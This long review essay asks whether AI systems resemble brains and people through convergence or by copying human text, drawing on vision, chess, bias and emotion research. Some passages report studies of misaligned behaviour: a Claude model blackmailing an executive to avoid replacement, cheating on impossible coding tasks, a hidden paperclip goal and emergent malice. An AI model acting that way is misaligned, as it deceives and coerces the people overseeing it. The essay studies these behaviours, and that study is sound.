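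These figures measure whether better networks resemble the brain more, not how closely any network resembles it. The correlation for language models could be 0.89 even if they all resembled the brain only slightly, as long as the better ones resembled it slightly more. The result for language models is also harder to interpret because the people who wrote the captions had already picked out what a human viewer would notice.

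Shen and colleagues also followed several networks through training and found that their match with the brain rose before their test scores did. In language models, the match levelled off after about a tenth of the training, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that brainlike representations may be a necessary step towards high ability. But the order is weak evidence for this, because a network might learn early to distinguish beaches from kitchens, which would improve its match with a brain looking at photographs, and only later learn what the tests require.

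Other studies of vision cast doubt on whether the trend continues. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 vision models with eight sets of recordings from humans and monkeys. They described the results with the curve

*S* = *E* − *A*(*X* + 10^λ)^(−α)

where *S* is the match with the brain, *X* is the amount of training, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. As *X* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches *E*, a ceiling that more training of the same kind cannot raise. The match levelled off in all eight sets. A network with a brain-inspired design did well after little training, but other designs caught up as training increased. This supports Pope's view that data matter more than design. Yet further training on brain recordings usually improved the match,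 so ordinary training had left out something that these networks could learn.

Earlier work from the same laboratory, summarised in EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), found that as networks were scaled up, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their match with neural activity levelled off. Abilities can evidently keep converging after the mechanisms behind them have stopped doing so.

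Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared how accurately vision models labelled ImageNet photographs with how well they predicted the activity of neurons in a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects. Up to an accuracy of about 70%, more accurate models predicted the neurons' activity better. The best models at that accuracy explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above it, more accurate models made worse predictions. One model from 2023 recognised objects better than people did, but predicted the neurons' activity no better than a model from 2019.

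To find out why, Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each model's answer. The most accurate models relied more on backgrounds, textures and even labels in the picture. Models trained to use the same parts as people also predicted the activity of monkey neurons better. These networks can therefore learn to see more like primates, but training for accuracy alone doesn't reliably make them do so.

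The three studies disagree about the best vision models. Shen and colleagues report that the match with the brain keeps rising slowly, Gokce and colleagues that it levels off, and Linsley and colleagues that it falls. Differences in their recordings and measures may explain some of this. In all three, the match improved most clearly among weaker models. There is therefore good evidence that learning to see at all makes a network somewhat more like a brain, but much less evidence that surpassing human accuracy does.

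### Images that only a network would recognise

In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested networks without using brain recordings. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural picture or sound did. From that layer onwards, the network responded to the two inputs in nearly the same way. If the network was insensitive to the same details as people are, people should have recognised the artificial version too. When the researchers used late layers, people usually couldn't recognise it, and many of the pictures looked like coloured static.

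Other networks usually couldn't recognise these inputs either, so each network had learned to ignore different things. This counts against convergence among networks as well as with brains. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture made their artificial inputs easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural ones. Standard comparisons with the brain did not predict which networks would produce the most recognisable inputs.

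Convergence matters for AI risk partly because people hope to predict what an AI will do in unfamiliar circumstances. Feather's results show that agreement on familiar inputs may not extend that far. A network and a person could agree about every ordinary photograph and still differ over specially designed static. One might object that nobody sees such images outside a laboratory, but they are relevant here because they are unfamiliar.

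### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim of convergence among networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks with different designs, tasks and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who know the world outside only by its shadows. A picture and a sentence are like two shadows of the same scene, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text might both come to represent the scene itself.

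Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare vision models with language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same with the captions in the language model, and then counted how many of the ten were the same. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of *k* nearest neighbours, the score is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / *k*

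averaged over all the pictures. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16, which is fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave it open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement obscured by noise or major differences that remain unexplained.

They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations are good enough for a large number of tasks, larger networks are better able to find the best one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. They also show how pictures and text could lead to the same result in an idealised world. Suppose snow appears in 1% of scenes, sledges appear in 1%, and both appear together in 0.5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.01%, so they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts. A network trained to recognise which things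 go together can learn to give each pair *a* and *b* a similarity of

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

plus a constant. For snow and sledges, this is log 50, or about 3.9. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, and no two scenes shared either, the frequencies would be the same in both. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond one to one. Alexei Efros, who advised three of the hypothesis's four authors, thinks they are wrong. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), he points out that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. He also says that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. Phillip Isola, the senior author, replies that science looks for what is universal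 and common features explain more than differences do.

Some of the apparent agreement came from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain that centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity, can give a positive score even to two unrelated networks. This false similarity grows when the networks have more units and shrinks when researchers use more pictures. Depth also raises the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives networks with 40 and 24 layers 960 chances to match.

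To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs usually produced. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's CKA score and its ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place things.

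The 630-model study also used CKA, without this correction, so size may explain some of its 0.89 correlation. Size probably doesn't explain all of it, because Shen and colleagues used many more pictures and found that nearest-neighbour measures ranked the networks in much the same order.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement about neighbours is only rough. If a collection of 1,024 captioned pictures contains just two cars, a vision model and a language model will probably both choose the second car as a neighbour of the first. In a collection of millions, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption that names the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

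| What Koepke and colleagues compared | Result with a much larger collection |
|---|---|
| A vision model and a language model, ten nearest neighbours | Fell from 0.135 to 0.008 |
| Two vision models, or two language models | Stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 |
| A vision model and a language model, nearest 1% of the collection | Stayed about the same |

The nearest 1% of 15 million pictures is 150,000, so the stable result concerns very broad categories. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, greater ability on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer brought the increase in agreement with vision models expected from the original trend.

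This is strong evidence that present vision and language models do not share a single representation of the world. They still converge in a weaker sense, since both kinds of model separate cars from dogs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is also more cautious than its title, because it says networks can't fully converge if their data contain different information. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by listing which tests of agreement they pass, which would clarify such disputes. Even agreement about broad categories is not fully independent evidence, because people took the photographs and wrote the text, and both reflect what people think is worth recording.

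### Why brains and networks might agree

Similar images, similar tasks and some shared design features could explain any similarity between brains and vision models. One shared feature is convolution, in which a network checks every part of an image for the same small pattern. Engineers took this idea partly from research on the visual cortex, so it was copied and is not an example of convergence.

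Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, discuss this explanation but add that efficient prediction in a changing world favours features that stay reliable when conditions change. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them. That works until it meets cows on beaches, each of which it has to remember as an exception. Suppose the grass rule takes *B* bits to store, each exception takes another *e* bits, and a rule based on the shape of a cow takes *A* bits but needs no exceptions. The shape rule is more economical once the number of exceptions is greater than

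(*A* − *B*) / *e*

With 1,000 bits for the shape rule, 200 for the grass rule and 10 for each exception, this happens after 80 exceptions.

The argument resembles Minsky's case for economy, and it can explain why brains and networks both learn about shapes. It also predicts that networks will keep using shortcuts if exceptions are rare, which may be why some of Linsley's most accurate models relied on backgrounds. Dittrich and Kinne propose training networks of the same design on the same data while varying how much conditions change. If their theory is right, more varied conditions should make networks more brainlike, even when their accuracy on familiar pictures stays the same.

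### Repeated inventions in AI

Engineers also keep reinventing certain designs. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* counted 14 features that were each invented at least three times by different groups. It also applies a stricter rule, which counts inventions as separate only if they came from different areas of AI and had no authors in common. Under this rule, attention still has four origins, as does gating, which controls how much information passes through part of a network.

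But people in different areas can read the same papers. In 2020, researchers applied transformers to image recognition, deliberately taking the design from language processing. Cryptography has a better example of independent invention. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, secretly worked out how two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. American academics published the same idea a few years later without knowing about the British work. A few cases like this in AI would be better evidence of convergence than a long list of published inventions. Such cases may exist, since AI companies now keep many of their designs secret.

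The paper also counts 125 named designs that appeared between 2012 and 2024 and fits a curve that levels off at about 142. This could mean that engineers have found most of the designs that work, or that they have stopped looking elsewhere. Huh and colleagues note that a design's success depends partly on whether it suits the available computer chips, and that researchers often try to imitate human thinking. Laboratories with the same chips and the same aim may choose similar designs even if very different ones would work as well.

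### The dispute over grid cells

A more specific claim of convergence is about navigation. Rats and other mammals have neurons called grid cells. Each grid cell fires at many places as the animal moves around, and these places form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to keep track of a simulated rat's position from its speed and changes of direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed gridlike patterns, although nobody had programmed them to. Evolution and training seemed to have produced the same solution to the same problem.

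In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of networks on this kind of task with different settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended on details such as the exact form of the signals the networks were trained to produce, which imitated those of another kind of neuron in the brain. The researchers concluded that the grids resulted more from these choices than from the task.

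Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built similar models, replied that their mathematical theory already predicted which settings would produce grids, and that many of the networks that failed to produce them used settings for which it predicted none. This defends the theory well but doesn't restore the simple argument for convergence. If most networks can do the task without grids, then grids are at best useful for navigation, not necessary. Researchers who know what a brain contains may also choose settings that produce it, in which case the resemblance is partly due to their choices.

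### What AlphaZero learned about chess

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, provides a cleaner test because it learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. If it developed the same ideas as human players, it can't have copied them from human games.

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. They took features that a conventional chess program calculates, such as the value of each side's pieces, threats and the safety of the king. For each concept, they looked for a weighted sum of the activity *z* in one layer that would give its value *c* in any position:

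*c* ≈ *w* · *z* + *b*

The weights *w* and the constant *b* were the same for every position. Many human concepts could be read this way, and they became much easier to read as training progressed. This is strong evidence that different learners can arrive at the same concepts, at least in a game with fixed rules. It doesn't show that AlphaZero uses those concepts just as people do, since a network can contain information that has little effect on its moves.

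AlphaZero took a different route to its chess knowledge than humans did. In recorded human games, players at first opened mostly with the king's pawn and later used a wider range of moves. AlphaZero began by trying all the opening moves about equally and then settled on a few. This fits Conway Morris's picture of different histories leading to much the same result. Some details depended on chance, since separate training runs could end with different preferred replies to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening.

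In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that humans lack, which a search for human concepts can't find. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero selected with worse alternatives, and searched for patterns of activity that distinguished the two. To check that a pattern was a usable concept, they tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. They kept only patterns that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human ones.

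Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. The study had only four players, and practice could explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that AlphaZero had learned concepts that even the best players could learn from. Many of these concepts combined familiar considerations in unfamiliar ways. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero weighs those considerations differently from human players, for example because it never learned human rules of thumb about what each piece is worth.

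The new concepts were therefore not completely alien. But the researchers had discarded any that the weaker program couldn't learn, and people may be unable to understand some of the discarded ones. Chess is also unusually favourable to convergence, because everyone plays by the same rules and bad ideas soon lead to losses. Learners that have to make sense of the whole world can differ in which parts of it they represent in detail, as the vision and language models did.

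AlphaZero is good evidence for the weak claim that abilities recur and for part of the middle claim that mechanisms recur. It doesn't support the claim that motives recur, because its goal of winning came from the reward DeepMind chose.

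## Whether language models are humanlike by convergence or by copying

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it can't have copied its chess ideas from people. Language models make some of the same illogical choices as people, express frustration and apologise, but they may have copied these traits, since people wrote most of the text they learned from. A trait that a model picks up from human writing is more like an inherited trait than one that evolved separately. It makes the model more like us, but it doesn't show that a machine trained on something else would have the same trait.

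### Distilling human minds

Cannell's claim that the width of mind design space is irrelevant relies on a technique called distillation, which engineers can use to partly copy a neural network without seeing its connections. They collect many examples of the network's inputs and outputs, then train a second network to give the same outputs. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that training a model on the internet distills human minds in the same way. Human writing records what human brains produced, so a network that learns to predict it partly copies human minds. He says this view correctly predicted that language models would share human quirks, such as trouble multiplying numbers and a weakness for flattery.

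Cannell's argument would hold even if human minds were a tiny part of the space of possible minds, just as a plaster cast resembles the face it came from however many other shapes plaster could take. It is therefore a reason to expect humanlike AI that doesn't depend on convergence, and if he is right, humanlike chatbots are poor evidence for convergence. But the argument covers only what the training text contains. It has little bearing on a system trained mostly by trial and error, or on the many things people leave out of their writing, including motives they are ashamed of or have never noticed.

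One reader accepted that simulating a human mind may be the easiest way to predict human text, but denied that this ties a model to human values. The reader called the ability to express and imitate our values "a capability, not a constraint", and said users can easily get a model to behave badly with the right prompt. This is a good objection to the hope that copying makes AI safe, but a weaker one to the claim that copying makes AI humanlike, because people also wrote about bad behaviour, which a badly behaved model may be imitating.

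Cannell's argument resembles Bostrom's idea of "predictability through inheritance." Bostrom suggested that a software copy of a human brain, known as a whole brain emulation, might keep some human motives, even if it became superintelligent. But he warned that these motives could easily be corrupted during the copying, or later as the copy was run and enhanced.

Both dangers seem greater for a language model than for an emulation. An accurate emulation would copy the machinery that produces a person's motives. A language model has different machinery and learns from what millions of people wrote, so it may learn how people with a certain motive write without acquiring the motive. Developers then alter it with reinforcement learning before releasing it.

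### Where the biases come from

People are more willing to accept a treatment with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are the same. Psychologists call this the framing effect, and some language models show it too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigated which stage of training such biases come from. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text. In the fine-tuning the paper studied, the model then learns from examples of instructions and good responses.

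The researchers used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each separately on its own examples and on the other's. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases. To measure anchoring, for instance, they asked a model how much of something to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. They scored the difference between the answers from −1 to 1, where a positive score meant a bias in the expected direction.

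Versions of T5 and OLMo with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than versions with the same fine-tuning examples. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. But not all the biases were humanlike. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to let prior beliefs affect judgments about whether an argument is logical. T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Afterwards T5 scored 0.50, while OLMo scored −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction.

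The experiment shows that pretraining affects the biases more than fine-tuning does, but not whether the biases are copied. Pretraining exposes a model to many biased human decisions. It also forces a network of limited size to find shortcuts that usually work, and human biases may come from shortcuts that arose for a similar reason. If so, some of the likeness could be convergent. Pretraining the same model on different collections of text would help distinguish these explanations, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive to be realistic.

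### Emotions learned from stories

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have looked for the source of chatbots' emotional language inside a network. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, then recorded the network's internal activity as it processed them. If *h*ₑ is the average activity for stories about emotion *e*, and *h* is the average across all the emotions, the difference

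*v*ₑ = *h*ₑ − *h*

is a pattern, or vector, that represents the emotion. The researchers also removed parts of each vector that were active in unemotional text.

The vectors responded to the meaning of a message, not only to its emotional words. When a user felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000. The vectors varied most along a dimension that correlated with how pleasant people find each emotion (0.81), and the next largest dimension correlated with how intense people find it (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by this structure because they thought a much simpler model of word meanings might show it too.

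The researchers also added vectors to the network's activity to see whether its behaviour changed. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that learned from company emails that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. On a set of impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted this vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. On one of those tasks, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

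These vectors evidently affect what the model does, but they are probably copied from human writing. The model uses them for fictional characters, users and itself, and Sofroniew and colleagues think it acquired most of them in pretraining. They found no lasting pattern of activity that corresponded to the assistant's own mood. The vectors mostly followed the emotion relevant to the current passage, although the network could access earlier passages.

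*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains how a model might have this structure without having emotions. Human text already contains the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame, so a network that compresses the text can inherit them. Adding an emotion vector would still change the model's behaviour, because the network uses these concepts to predict what people do. Better evidence that the model had its own emotions would be a pattern that followed its history and circumstances and that human concepts could not fully explain. Sofroniew and colleagues found a partial example, in which the "happy" vector became less active as Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens (fragments of text) with its work unfinished. But people also worry about deadlines, so a human concept could explain the change.

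The emotion researchers Goldenberg and Gross (2026) raise a different objection in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*. They argue that emotions do more than classify a situation and influence the response. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They see no such changes in Claude. They also point out that brain scans have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned concept of fear than like fear itself.

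Their second point fits copying well. The first is less secure. What a language model attends to depends on its internal activity, so an emotion vector could change its attention, and researchers could measure whether it does. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a biological body. They would accept evidence of lasting changes across several kinds of processing, which they think can occur even in a frightened crowd.

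### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general account of why chatbots seem human. To predict what people will write, a network has to model what they believe and want, so pretraining teaches it to simulate a vast range of characters. Later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant, and refines it. Users then interact mainly with this character rather than with the network that simulates it.

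Some of the best evidence for copying comes from the mistakes models make about themselves. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Copying easily explains these mistakes, but convergence hardly does, because nothing about intelligence in general would lead a computer program to claim that it has human ancestors, a laptop or clothes.

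Models also seem to copy which traits go together in people. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans. In later experiments, the requests asked for insecure code, and a model trained on the same kind of code did not become malicious in general. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while one who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions. If they are right, training a model on one trait can give it others because the traits occur together in human text, even if nothing about intelligence connects them.

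A language model can copy even an alien-looking goal from human writing. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Claude's training rewarded such a goal. Paperclips are a standard example in human writing about AI takeover, so the model was probably imitating a familiar kind of fictional AI. Outputs like this are therefore weak evidence of alien drives in an AI, as polite outputs are of kindness.

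Marks and colleagues compare the characters learned in pretraining to the forelimb of early vertebrates, which evolved into wings, flippers and arms. They mean that later training reuses what the network already has. The resemblance between chatbots and people also looks more like homology than convergence, although the similarity is passed on through text instead of genes.

### Strange intelligence

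Language models also make mistakes that people rarely make. Some models that were good at advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the *r*s in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, worked out that the sum was 8, answered that it was not, and then apologised and corrected itself.

Marks and colleagues think these errors are compatible with their account. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C may write an expert character who says so. Similarly, a network that can't count letters can't write a character who can. This explanation is plausible for miscounting, but it makes their account harder to test, because someone could explain almost any unhuman behaviour by saying that the network wrote its character badly.

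*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that we should expect AI to be brilliant at some tasks and incompetent at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it performs tasks as we do, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mechanisms. Even an octopus has to move around, find food and mate, whereas an AI has no such needs and runs on very different machinery. They therefore call AI the strangest intelligence we have met.

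They also deny that we can rank all minds on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and there is no neutral way to weight the countless goals and environments. So a system that makes a ridiculous mistake isn't necessarily stupid, and one with a high IQ score may lack the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of image recognition, where researchers can alter a picture in ways that people can't see but that cause a network to mislabel it. They cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that networks respond consistently to features of these pictures that are invisible to us. They compare this to the convergent evolution of flight, in which different lineages solved the same problem with different equipment. But people usually supply the labels that such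 networks learn from, so the networks may have copied our answers while finding their own way to reach them. A language model could learn to behave like us in the same way.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account gives too little weight to what language models learn from. An octopus shares more of our needs than a chatbot does, yet a chatbot's conversation is far more familiar to us than anything an octopus does. The emotion vectors suggest that the model is also somewhat like us internally, at least in how it arranges its concepts. Their account is more convincing about unfamiliar conditions, where a system that has learned our answers by a different method may suddenly stop giving them.

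### Predicting people and being like them

Yudkowsky objects that a network trained to predict people need not think like them. In his 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to predict that person's mistakes. She can play the part perfectly without being prone to the same mistakes herself.

Yudkowsky adds that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who picks the prime numbers 89 and 97 can multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97". A network that reads only the first number has to factorise it to predict the other two. With much larger primes, writing the list is still easy but predicting it is practically impossible. Since predicting text is a different and harder task than being human, he concludes that it would be surprising if the network ended up thinking as humans do.

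The actress example shows that predicting a motive is different from having it, but Yudkowsky's broader conclusion is less secure. One commenter pointed out that he had described the training task, which doesn't settle what kind of mind the task produces. The commenter added that a different way of thinking would come from a different task, not from a harder one. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people are predictors at one level of description, since our brains predict what we will sense next. Predicting is therefore compatible with having motives, though this doesn't show that a language model has ours.

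Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views of the network that produces the assistant character. In the first, the network is an alien agent and the assistant is only its mask. AI researchers often draw this agent as a many-tentacled monster called a shoggoth. In the second, the network is more like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own.

The evidence is mixed. When researchers left out the usual conversation formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. A simple text predictor would do the same, and there was no sign of an agent with plans of its own.

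In another test, a user said that a coin toss would decide whether the task was a harmless probability problem or a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the user's sentence about how the coin had landed. It gave the result leading to the harmless task a probability of 88% and the other result 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the model usually favoured the task it preferred, while the pretrained network it was made from typically gave each result about 50%. The assistant's preferences had evidently affected what the model wrote for the user as well. This could mean that the network now has preferences of its own, or just that it has learned to write conversations that suit the assistant.

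### Whether later training wears the likeness away

If language models are humanlike because they copy people, the likeness may not last if reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes predicts, despite the evidence from humans and language models, that a future superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits from doing so, unless researchers invent new techniques to prevent it. A commenter on the post suggested that an optimist might reply that a system that starts as an imitation of people could keep humanlike goals even as reinforcement learning makes it superintelligent. The commenter added that Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent this way. His prediction is therefore mainly about a different kind of AI, which might never be humanlike at all.

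Some humanlike traits should survive reinforcement learning better than others. Under the Price equation, training doesn't change a trait that is unrelated to what scores well. Saying "our ancestors" may not affect a model's score, but admitting that it hasn't finished a task may lower the score a lot. Training can also strengthen motives with no close human counterpart, as it seems to have done when o3 became more responsive to its grader.

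Sofroniew and colleagues measured how later training changed Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its emotion vectors activated in much the same pattern before and after, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. The training made the model more "brooding" and "gloomy" and less "playful" and "spiteful". This looks more like an adjustment of a humanlike character than a replacement. But the researchers used the same vectors before and after training, so they could not have detected an entirely new representation with no human counterpart.

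Safety training can also suppress humanlike traits by accident. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes research in which safety training made models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, and also to animals and natural objects. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers used a set of 3,096 prompts and responses to find the difference between a model's average activity when it affirmed that it was conscious and when it denied it. Pushing the model's activity towards affirmation restored human beliefs and values, which suggests that training had hidden those traits without erasing them.

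A commenter on *The persona selection model*, the LessWrong version of the post by Marks and colleagues, asked what will happen when developers spend more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, and pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this gradually distorts the character that the model first learned. Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when training after pretraining grew substantially, but they had not measured this. They think it could become much less accurate in future, especially if developers train AI on tasks unlike anything in human writing, such as running equipment in hundreds of factories. They also note that new models learn from text about earlier chatbots. Over time, models may get more of their character from other AI systems and less from people.

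### How to separate copying from convergence

The clearest test would be to remove a trait from the training text and see whether models develop it anyway. Researchers could train several copies of the same network on different versions of that text, then give them all the same reinforcement learning.

| Training text | If models copy the trait | If intelligence produces the trait |
|---|---|---|
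| Ordinary human text | The trait appears | The trait appears |
| Text with every trace of the trait removed | The trait is absent | The trait appears anyway |
| Text with the same amount of other material removed | The trait appears | The trait appears |
| Text rewritten to show the opposite trait | The opposite trait appears | The original trait appears, or at least weakens the opposite one |

Removing every trace of a trait from the training data would be very hard. If the trait appeared in one of every 1,000 documents in a collection of ten billion, a filter that caught 99.9% of these documents would still leave 10,000. Deleting words such as "angry" would also miss stories that show anger without naming it, such as those in which somebody slams a door. Rewriting the text might work better, because a few missed examples would matter less if most of the others showed the opposite trait.

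Nobody seems to have run the full comparison on a large language model. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) discusses a version proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which developers would train a model on text with no content about conscious experience. It suggests WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, as a partial substitute, but that model can't hold a conversation or write new text. The paper concludes that removing mentions of consciousness would not be enough, and that removing everything subjective would leave something that was hardly human knowledge.

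Other researchers have tried parts of the test. In a 2026 experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues increased the share of pretraining text that described AI behaving badly or well, and the finished assistants behaved worse or better accordingly, which is direct evidence of copying. Tice and colleagues also pretrained models on text from which they had filtered out discussion of AI. This is closer to the full test, but they were studying what models learn from descriptions of AI, not whether a human trait comes back once its traces are removed. *Who Put the I in AI?* proposes to trace what a model says about its own experience through many stages of training, and to count the matching sentences in its training text. That could show when a claim first appears and how often people had written something similar, though a match would not prove that the model needed those sentences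 to make the claim.

Researchers could also study agents that have seen almost no human text. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes placing such agents in simple virtual worlds, initially without language or a concept of self, to see whether they develop a word for something like consciousness from their tasks alone. Copying would be an unlikely explanation for such a word, but the choice of tasks might explain it, since the worlds' designers could build in a need for the concept. If no such word appeared, the agents might be too limited to need one.
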